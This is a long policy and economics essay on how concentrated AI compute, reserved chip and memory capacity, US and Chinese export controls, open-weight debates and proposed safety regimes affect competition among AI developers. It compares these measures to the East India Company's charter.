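Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, less than any one of the leading American cloud firms, though this figure excludes smuggled chips.

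Entry at this stage is slow mainly because it is expensive. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the companies' own spending plans for 2026.

| Company | Planned capital spending in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion |
| Google | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $170 billion |
| Meta | $135–145 billion |
| Total | $720–740 billion |

The five largest cloud operators spent $181.5 billion on property and equipment in the second quarter (Chen, 2026, *Hyperscale capex dollar is buying less Nvidia*). In the same quarter, customers worldwide spent $143 billion on cloud infrastructure services (ServerNews, 2026, *Рынок облачных услуг во II квартале показал самый высокий темп роста*). Some of the operators' spending went into Amazon's warehouses and computers that Google and Meta use themselves. Even so, a new cloud company faces rivals that together invest more than the whole market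 takes in. The nearest substitutes for the large operators are smaller firms such as CoreWeave, which specialise in renting out AI chips.

Money has not been enough to end the shortage, even for the largest buyers. Microsoft cut its 2026 plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity. Its chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said demand still exceeded supply (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*).

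The companies that own compute are often not the ones that train frontier models on it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates how much compute each leading developer was using at the end of 2025, in units equal to one H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022. The estimates are tentative, especially for Google and Meta.

| Developer | Compute, in H100 equivalents | Where it comes from |
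|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | A little under 2 million | Its parent company |
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | Mainly Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, with later deals with Google and Amazon |
| Anthropic | 1 million or more | Mainly Amazon and Google, with CoreWeave and xAI added in 2026 |
| xAI, now SpaceXAI | 600,000–700,000 | Mostly its own data centres in Memphis |
| Meta's frontier AI group | Probably less than OpenAI | Its parent company, which also rents from Google, Oracle and CoreWeave |

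The world had about 16 million H100 equivalents in operation then, so these five developers probably used less than half of the total. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20%. That left a lot of compute for other uses, such as recommending videos and running open-weight models, and a newcomer could in principle outbid whoever was using it.

The room for newcomers may shrink, though. Epoch AI considers a case in which OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's compute, and each year their compute quadruples while the world's total triples. Their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. Epoch AI calls this a naive illustration, and such growth would need extraordinary amounts of money, but OpenAI did quadruple its compute in both 2024 and 2025.

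Several suppliers of computing power compete with their own customers. Google, for example, rents chips to Anthropic and OpenAI. In the spring of 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of a second one for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 held about 300,000 H100 equivalents, nearly half of what xAI had been using. A company determined to deny its rivals compute would not have signed that deal. Still, a supplier that later wanted the chips for its own models could decline to renew the lease.

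### How reserved capacity keeps later entrants out

A supplier with a full order book serves the customers who booked first. Suppose a foundry can make 100,000 advanced wafers a month and its customers have reserved 90,000. A newcomer that needs 15,000 can't get them until a contract ends, a customer gives up its place or a new factory opens, although no law forbids the sale. The amount left for newcomers is

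*open supply = capacity × (1 − reserved share).*

If the reserved share rises from 50% to 70%, open supply falls from half of capacity to 30%, a drop of 40%.

Reservations harm newcomers less than they appear to if the customers with contracts would have bought the same chips anyway, because their demand has left the open market too. Reservations do more damage when a company books capacity it doesn't need, or when a newcomer would pay more for the chips than the company holding them. The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed in 1983 that a firm can profit from raising its rivals' costs even if its own costs don't fall. Tying up a scarce input is one way to do this. Subletting spare capacity, as xAI did, has the opposite effect.

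Investment can strengthen a supplier's tie to one developer. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI. Each developer then spends much of its money on its investors' cloud services. The investor gets a dependable customer and a share of any profits, so it has a reason to serve that developer first when chips are short. A newcomer without such a backer may have to pay in advance or pay more. But the ties are not exclusive, since Anthropic and OpenAI both rent from several suppliers, including Google and Amazon.

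Cloud companies also make long commitments to their own suppliers. According to Fitzgerald, Google's parent Alphabet had $924 billion in future purchase commitments at the end of September, more than four and a half times its planned capital spending for 2026. It had another $152 billion in obligations such as leases that had not yet begun. When a new factory or power station opens, companies like Alphabet may already have bought much of its output.

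Long contracts also help to pay for those factories. Memory makers have often expanded during a boom and then lost money when prices collapsed, so a customer's promise to buy for five years makes building safer. A contract can therefore reduce what a newcomer can buy in 2026 but increase what is available in 2029.

### The memory shortage

Memory is the clearest case of buyers reserving supply. The research firm IDC estimated, in a forecast reported on December 3, 2026, that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders took up about half of the available capacity for DRAM and for NAND, the memory that keeps data when the power is off. IDC expects new capacity to go to AI and servers first and doesn't expect the shortage to ease until the second half of 2028 (Gangwar, 2026, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*).

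DRAM prices had already risen sharply. Third-quarter DRAM revenue was almost $200 billion, 369% more than a year earlier, according to 凤凰网's *全球DRAM市场营收同比暴增369%* (2026). Shipments grew by only about 4%. Counterpoint's analysts attributed the boom mainly to higher prices and said that customers now competed to secure supply instead of bargaining over price. Developers can't escape the shortage just by using less HBM, because AI agents also need general-purpose processors. Nvidia's newest racks have 1.5 terabytes of ordinary DRAM for each of these processors, nearly three times as much as the previous generation.

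Large buyers responded by signing longer contracts. In July, Samsung said it was moving 60–70% of its memory capacity into binding multi-year agreements, as Chen reported in *Samsung* (2026). The AI and cloud companies' agreements run for three to five years, according to Han's *Memory giants lock in up to 70% of capacity under long-term deals* (2026).

Many of these contracts also limit the price. TrendForce estimates that price ceilings apply to about half of all DRAM purchases (박, 2026, *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장*). It expects the contract price of ordinary DRAM to rise by 10–15% in the fourth quarter. Suppose an established buyer and a newcomer start at the same price, but the established buyer has reached its ceiling while the newcomer's price rises 15% each quarter. After three quarters, the newcomer pays 52% more for the same memory.

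So far, makers of phones and computers have lost the most from the memory shortage. IDC expects phone shipments to fall from 1.27 billion in 2025 to 953 million in 2027, and shipments of phones under $200 to fall from 533 million to about 180 million. In EMSNow's *Global Memory Shortage Crisis*, IDC calls competition for wafers a zero-sum game, because a wafer used for high-bandwidth memory in an Nvidia chip can't also supply memory for a mid-range phone.

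The memory shortage is good evidence that rich buyers with long contracts can push others out of a market. It is weaker evidence that they can push out a new AI developer, because AI companies as a group are taking the memory. A developer that rents its compute gets memory along with the chips, so it needs no contract with Samsung, but it pays higher rents because of the shortage. Epoch AI reported in May that the hourly price of renting an AI chip had risen by about 30% that year. A developer that wanted to build its own data centres would be more exposed to the shortage. In June, IDC (2026) described a widening gap between buyers that had locked in memory supplies and those that had not.

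### Kimi K3 and the cost of running a free model

On July 17, 2026, Moonshot presented Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model. It ranked behind only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Artificial Analysis's comparison and was much cheaper than its American rivals (Shen, 2026, *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*). Three days later, Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions because it lacked the computing capacity to serve them. It still planned to publish the model's weights by July 27 so that other organisations could run K3 themselves.

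Downloading K3 costs almost nothing, but running it takes a lot of hardware. If the model is compressed to half a byte per parameter, as large models often are, its weights fill 1,400 gigabytes. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone need at least 18 chips, and users' conversations need additional memory. At an illustrative rent of $3 per chip per hour, 18 chips cost about $473,000 a year, and a 30% rise in rents adds another $142,000. A company with thousands of users can spread that cost across them, but a small firm with a few dozen would do better to pay a hosting company for each query.

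Publishing the weights therefore gave Moonshot a way to reach customers it could not serve itself. In an interview for *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution argues that this makes use of computing capacity other companies have already built. Chan expected large platforms such as Databricks to offer K3, while Moonshot would go on selling its own subscriptions. Chan also thinks US export controls on chips make the strategy more attractive to Chinese developers but don't fully explain it.

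Open-weight models give customers the benefit of more competition, because several hosts can offer the same model and undercut each other, and no host can take the weights away from the others. But all the hosts need chips, so if a strong model is free and the chips to run it are scarce, much of the income goes to the owners of the chips. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer open-weight models on their clouds alongside models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so they can earn money whichever model a customer prefers.

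K3 is also evidence that compute does not decide everything. Moonshot had far less compute than the leading American developers, yet K3 came close to their models. The subscription pause shows that Moonshot could not serve everyone who wanted K3 at the price it had set. It might have avoided the pause by charging more, and companies that suddenly become popular often run short of capacity for a while. The shortage limited how much of the market Moonshot could win directly, but the company still put pressure on the leaders' prices.

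### How firms get round the chokepoints

Google's TPUs are the best evidence that a rich company can escape dependence on Nvidia. Google has used them in its data centres since 2015, and now sells TPU systems to other companies as well as renting them out. Anthropic, which uses TPUs, Trainium and Nvidia chips, shows that a developer without its own chips can also avoid relying on a single designer. But TSMC makes both TPUs and Nvidia's chips, and both need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so Google is less dependent on Nvidia but still depends on the same suppliers.

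Cloud companies' spending may also show that Nvidia's position is weakening. In the second quarter of 2026, Nvidia received 26.8 cents of every dollar that the five largest cloud operators spent on property and equipment, down from a peak of 33.2 cents three quarters earlier. The operators may be buying more of other designers' chips. But Nvidia's share would have fallen by the same amount if they had bought the same Nvidia chips and their total spending had risen by 24%, for example because of more expensive memory and more buildings. AMD does not seem to be the cause. In August, *AMD Catches The Agentic AI Wave And Will Ride It Up Masterfully* (Morgan, 2026) suggested that AMD might not be taking any of Nvidia's share of AI systems.

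Chinese companies are trying to replace several stages of the supply chain at once. Huawei designs AI chips, SMIC makes them without EUV machines, and CXMT makes memory. SMIC's revenue rose 20% in one quarter, and the company has almost caught up with Samsung's foundry business. TrendForce attributes that growth largely to orders for laptops and PCs and to the supporting chips in AI servers, so it is weak evidence that SMIC can make advanced AI processors. A complete Chinese supply chain would give developers there an alternative even if its chips were slower, since they could use more of them. Doing so would require more electricity and many more working chips from each factory.

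More efficient hardware and models also let each chip do more work. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times while raw computing power grew 2.6 times, so each unit of raw computing power could do almost 1.8 times as much of this work. Meta expects to make its Muse model more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. These gains help developers with little compute, but they have not ended the scarcity. Chip rents rose in 2026 even though models were becoming cheaper to run, because people used the models so much more.

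Rapid growth in supply also weakens any one company's control of computing power. The world's AI computing capacity has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. At that rate, a company that reserved 10% of capacity and bought no more would have 3% after one year and less than 1% after two. To keep rivals short of compute, it would have to continue buying most of the new supply.

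### A chokepoint compared with a charter

The East India Company's charter covered every English ship that might sail to Asia, including ships not yet built, whereas a reservation at TSMC covers a set number of wafers for a set period. TSMC can't sue a customer for going to Samsung, and ASML can't stop another company from developing an EUV machine, although its patents protect particular designs. A rival with enough money and patience can therefore get past a chokepoint, but Thomas Sandys could not get past the charter. However, a developer that needs chips in 2027 can't get them from a factory that opens in 2028, so for a year or two a chokepoint can have much the same practical effect as the charter.

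ASML's position, like the VOC's hold on nutmeg, comes from controlling the only source of a product rather than from a charter. The VOC gained that control by conquest, and ASML by solving an engineering problem that its competitors gave up on. The VOC also sold the nutmeg itself, whereas ASML does not develop AI models, so its monopoly gives no AI developer exclusive control of the market.

A supplier's control of a chokepoint can even weaken AI developers. Nvidia and TSMC take part of the income that a developer would otherwise keep, and both normally gain when several customers bid against each other. Nvidia has an added reason to want more buyers, since its four or five largest customers provided about half of its data-centre revenue between 2024 and 2026. An established developer still benefits from a chip shortage if it reserved chips early and newcomers can't get them, but it has to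 keep paying its suppliers for that protection.

ASML is the only firm in the supply chain with a complete monopoly, though TSMC comes close to one in the most advanced chips. Nvidia is dominant but faces serious competition from its largest customers. Memory and cloud computing are oligopolies whose members compete even when supply is short.

No AI developer has a comparable position. Google comes closest because it trains frontier models, designs its own chips and owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute. It could hurt Anthropic badly by refusing to renew Anthropic's compute contracts, since Amazon could not quickly replace that much capacity. But Google would lose one of its biggest cloud customers, and it still needs TSMC to make its chips.

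## Whether governments are creating exclusive rights in AI

No AI developer controls enough of the chip supply to shut out its rivals, but a government could exclude those rivals by law, as Elizabeth I did for the East India Company. Many government measures favour some firms over others, but a measure creates an exclusive right like a charter's only if it names who may operate, forbids others from operating, and lets the holder profit from their exclusion.

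The charter of 1600 met all three conditions. A driving licence does not meet all three, because anyone who passes the test can get one, and drivers earn nothing from other people's failures. New York's taxi medallions are harder to classify. The city named no company, but it limited the number of medallions so tightly that by 2014 one could sell for more than $1 million. A licence open to any firm that meets the requirements may therefore become a privilege if the state limits how many firms can get one.

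The table applies the test to the charter and to measures that governments had adopted or considered by early December 2026.

| Measure | Names who may operate? | Forbids others? | Lets the holder profit from their exclusion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| English charter of 1600 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| US controls on chips for China | Mostly by nationality | From buying the chips, not from building AI | Yes, American developers as a group |
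| Paid licences for Nvidia's H200 chips | Yes, both seller and buyers | From this trade only | A little, for the approved buyers |
| China's draft export controls | No | From some exports without a licence | Hardly |
| Ban on open-weight models (not adopted) | No | From one way of releasing models | Yes, developers of closed models |
| White House influence over access to new models | Yes, the users | For a time | Yes, some early users |
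| Safety rules for large developers | No | Only those that don't comply | Only if few rivals can comply |
| A sole authorised developer (proposed) | Yes | Yes | Depends on who gets the income |

### Chip exports to China

In 2022 the United States began requiring licences to export the most powerful AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent the chips in other countries. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 is meant to stop them from using rented computing to get round the controls, according to BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that issued it.

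Under the rule summarised in the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide more than a set amount of computing to companies based in China or certain other countries. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 chip performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a score of 15,832. The limit therefore equals about 758 H200s, far fewer than a frontier developer uses.

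Chip controls restrict foreigners, whereas the East India Company's charter bound only English subjects. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can all gain when a Chinese rival runs short of chips, but they still compete with each other, and the controls give none of them an advantage over the other two.

Some provisions of the new rule come closer to favouring particular firms. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, unless the recipient is a qualifying company with American headquarters or an American parent. A supplier can therefore send chips to a qualifying American cloud company's data centre in Malaysia without a licence, but would need one to send them to a Malaysian competitor.

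The rule also disadvantages chip designers that BIS has not approved or authorised. BIS presumes that an advanced chip from such a designer is a restricted data-centre chip, and the manufacturer now has fewer ways to show otherwise. This is the part of the chip rules that most resembles a charter, because BIS publishes the approved designers' names. But the list includes many competing companies, and BIS can add more.

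### Licences in return for a share of sales

The US government has also charged for exceptions to its controls. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from sales of some weaker chips in China in return for export licences. That December President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the proceeds going to the United States. Trump called the payment a tariff, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and they pass through the United States, where they incur a 25% import tariff, before going to China. They may take this route because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

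Since January 2026, officials have considered applications case by case, subject to security and supply conditions. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that they approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Nvidia's sales to China under these licences were $2.4 billion in the quarter ending October 25. If the tariff applied to the full sale price, the government's share was about $600 million. Nvidia then stopped shipping the chips, and its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent.

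These payments resemble the loans that the East India Company made in return for its trading privileges. But Nvidia paid for permission to sell, not to exclude AMD, which can apply to sell its MI325X chip under the same licensing rule. A government that takes a quarter of each sale also gains from more sales. The danger is that an exclusive licence would be worth more to a buyer. If two competing sellers would each make $2 billion in profit and a single seller would make $6 billion, the government could charge up to $4 billion for two licences or up to $6 billion for an exclusive one. Stuart kings understood this, and a modern government short of money could reach the same conclusion.

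The ten Chinese buyers hold something more like a privilege than Nvidia does, because a Chinese start-up that is not on the list cannot legally buy the same chips. So far the privilege has been worth little, because the Chinese government also restricts imports to reduce dependence on American technology. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the United States allows each buyer up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China. AsiaOne, citing Reuters, reports that about 600,000 chips were waiting in Hong Kong in November and that several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Ten thousand of these chips provide less than 1% of the computing power OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

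### China's draft controls

On October 16, 2026, China proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to its list of prohibited and restricted exports. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the draft would prohibit exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defence, core government work or critical infrastructure. Companies could still export restricted technologies if they followed the rules.

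How China's draft export rules treat open-weight models matters most for competition, because Chinese companies publish many of the strongest ones. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) explains that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but does not cover foreigners using them through an online interface. The draft also exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and simplifies licensing for open-source exports.

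Kimi K3 would therefore stay available, but its developer might need a licence to publish a successor that contained restricted technology. The draft gives no company an exclusive right, and its effect on competition depends on how readily officials grant licences. If they often refused, American developers could benefit most, because they would face fewer cheap rivals.

### The debate over open weights in Washington

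The case for restricting open-weight models is that developers cannot recall them after publishing them, and users can remove their safeguards. In mid-2026 American officials were also worried about Chinese models. A ban would not have named a favoured company, but it would have helped companies that keep their weights private. It would also have protected American developers from competition from models such as Kimi K3, which had probably prompted OpenAI's price cuts in July.

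In late July Anthropic joined Nvidia in opposing blanket bans on open-weight models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026). Anthropic stood to gain from such a ban because it sells access only to closed models. Nvidia's position is easier to explain, since anyone who runs an open model needs chips. Both companies could still support narrower limits, such as a ban on models above a certain level of ability.

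On August 4 the White House showed the leading AI companies a plan for testing powerful models before release. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, describe the reviews as voluntary. Xinhua reports that the plan exempted American open-weight models, but that the government might review them later if their abilities improved sharply. By September, according to Mozilla, Washington had debated a ban and decided against it.

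The November chip rule also formally removed an export classification for AI model weights that the previous administration had created in January 2025. This changed little for open models, since the classification had applied only to closed ones. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still help, but only at the right chokepoints.

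A ban would also have been hard to make effective. The government could have stopped American cloud companies from hosting Chinese models, but it could not have stopped people elsewhere from downloading them. American customers would have paid more while their foreign competitors kept access to the cheaper Chinese models.

### Who may use the newest models

Until the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI chose which customers got early access to their most powerful models. In June Trump signed an order allowing the government to examine certain models for up to 30 days before release. Critics soon objected to White House limits on new models (Combs, 2026, *Trump's Anthropic and OpenAI restrictions come under fire*). The administration also asked OpenAI to restrict the release of GPT-5.6.

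In July, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was deciding which companies and organisations could use the latest models. CNBC's report, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), also quotes a White House official who denied that the government approves private companies' releases. Both accounts could be accurate if officials made requests that companies felt unable to refuse. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) describes the change as a shift of power from technology companies to the government.

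The August plan asked developers to submit closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities for testing. Submission was voluntary, but some industry representatives told reporters that releasing a model without review would be risky. Xinhua reports that developers and the White House might disagree about which abilities count as the most advanced.

Early access can be a privilege for a customer. If a security company gets a powerful model two months before its competitors, it can sell a service that finds flaws they would miss. But the privilege lasts only until the general release, and it gives no one the sole right to develop AI. The developers lose sales while they wait for that release.

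Official discretion could still give one developer an advantage over another. Suppose two companies finish equally good models at the same time, and officials clear one immediately but hold back the other for three months. The first company would have the market to itself during the delay, even though its model was no better. Published standards and deadlines would make such favouritism harder, and a right of appeal would let the second company challenge the delay.

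### Safety rules and the cost of entry

Incumbents can use regulation to keep out competitors without asking for a monopoly. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Critics accused OpenAI of this in 2023, after its chief executive, Sam Altman, told the Senate that a new agency should license the most capable models. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of pursuing "regulatory capture" by spreading fear about AI.

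The worry has a sound economic basis because many compliance costs do not depend on a company's size. If audits, security checks and legal advice cost $20 million a year, they would equal 0.03% of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate of about $68 billion a year, but 40% of the revenue of a start-up with $50 million in annual sales.

But safety rules don't have to protect incumbents, because legislators can limit expensive duties to large companies. Altman asked the Senate not to burden start-ups or smaller open-source projects. A California law of 2025 applies only to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and reserves its heaviest duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million. The start-up in the example would avoid the heaviest duties even if it trained a model that large.

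The exemption reduces safety because compute is an imperfect guide to what a model can do. DeepSeek's V3 outperformed GPT-4 but took only about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, a thirtieth of California's threshold. A follower can therefore develop a model with a dangerous ability some time after the leader does, while staying below the threshold. Lowering the threshold would cover more such models but also burden more small firms.

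Who writes the rules also matters. On September 29, 2026, the White House and six companies agreed on a voluntary accord for what Trump calls "super intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the commitments cover internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine, 2026) lists Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia at the meeting, and notes that the White House was considering making the accord binding.

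The Super Intelligence Force, a task force, is putting the accord into practice. Its leader, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, may let industry leaders set up their own body to write safety standards (Daws, 2026, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*). The six companies could then help set the conditions that a seventh company would have to meet.

Adam Smith described an old version of this problem in the Levant Company. Unlike the East India Company, it had to admit any qualified merchant who paid a fee and accepted its rules. But it had once limited membership to wholesale merchants and required goods to leave from London on company ships, which put merchants in other ports at a disadvantage. In 1753 Parliament cut the fee to £20 and removed several of these restrictions.

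Industry bodies do not always become closed clubs. Finra, which American stockbrokers run and finance, has more than 3,000 member firms, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a public regulator, has to approve its rules. An AI body with similar supervision, and seats for customers and smaller developers, would be much less likely to exclude competitors.

Congress is considering a more public system. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before developers release advanced models, which according to the article would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. The SAFE AI Act would place government testers inside AI companies and could limit how quickly models' abilities grow. The FRONTIER Act would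 set no binding federal safety standards.

As Hashim and colleagues describe them, none of the three reserves AI development for named companies or fixes the number of licences. The SAFE AI Act could even reduce the leaders' advantage if it slowed them while followers caught up. But it would favour the leaders if its tests were so slow or expensive that only they could afford them.

### Proposals for a sole developer

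A few writers have proposed or predicted something much closer to a charter. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the US government would run a project to build superhuman AI by 2027 or 2028. He thought AI companies could not protect their models from Chinese spies, and that no chief executive should control such a powerful technology. He imagined that leading developers and cloud companies might more or less voluntarily combine their efforts with the government's, in a merger similar to the one that created the VOC.

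A national project need not be exclusive. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach human-level AI first. It proposed long-term contracts and funding for several leading companies, but no ban on other companies' work.

In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), which would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop the most advanced general-purpose AI. Member states would ban all other such work but leave narrower systems alone. The main reason was safety, since a single highly secure laboratory would have no competitor pushing it to cut corners. MAGIC would have an exclusive right, but its benefits would be shared among members instead of going to private shareholders.

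Nuclear energy is a precedent for exclusive government rights in a technology. In 1946 Congress gave a federal commission ownership of the country's fissile material and control of nearly all the plants that made it. Private contractors ran many of the plants but did not own the technology. In 1954 Congress began to let private firms own reactors under licence, so even a strict public monopoly can give way to licensing.

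Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought argued in 2024 against having a single Western AI project. They thought it would concentrate power too much, because competing projects can check each other and give governments and customers a choice. Merging the projects would end the race among American companies but could intensify the race with China. It would also simplify security but give foreign spies one extremely valuable target.

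An international monopoly would also need governments to join, and Hausenloy and colleagues did not try to explain how to persuade them. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority to control dangerous nuclear work, but the Soviet Union rejected the plan, partly because America would have kept its bombs until the controls were working. A ban on AI would need constant adjustment, because the amount of computing needed to reach a forbidden ability keeps falling.

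These objections are strongest against a permanent monopoly with weak outside control. A temporary one might be justified if competing developers were about to build something they could not control. Even then, its holder would have a strong interest in keeping it, as the East India Company did whenever its charter came up for renewal.

### Where policy was heading in late 2026

No measure in force in early December 2026 gave a company the sole right to develop or sell frontier AI. The H200 licences and the lists of early users came closest, because both named firms and left others out. But the licences covered one family of chips, early access lasted only until general release, and the government could withdraw either. American and Chinese officials were also working against each other, so a company with permission from one government might still be unable to trade.

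Policy was moving towards more government control over what frontier developers could release. In October, Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the task force had told developers to report incidents. By December it had given them until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors. The bills in Congress would turn informal pressure into law, though most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect for 18 months. On chips, the United States was tightening controls on foreigners while favouring American companies abroad.

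Open-weight models had escaped a ban, and none of this activity reserved AI for one firm. The greater risk was that governments would become reluctant to restrain the firms they already had. Marcuzzi and Terzi argue that a state in a geopolitical race hesitates to curb its national champion because doing so might help a foreign rival. They write mainly about SpaceX but say the same pressures could apply to AI. Several American champions were still competing in late 2026, so the government could restrain one without losing the race. It would be less free to do so if a crash or a merger left only one.
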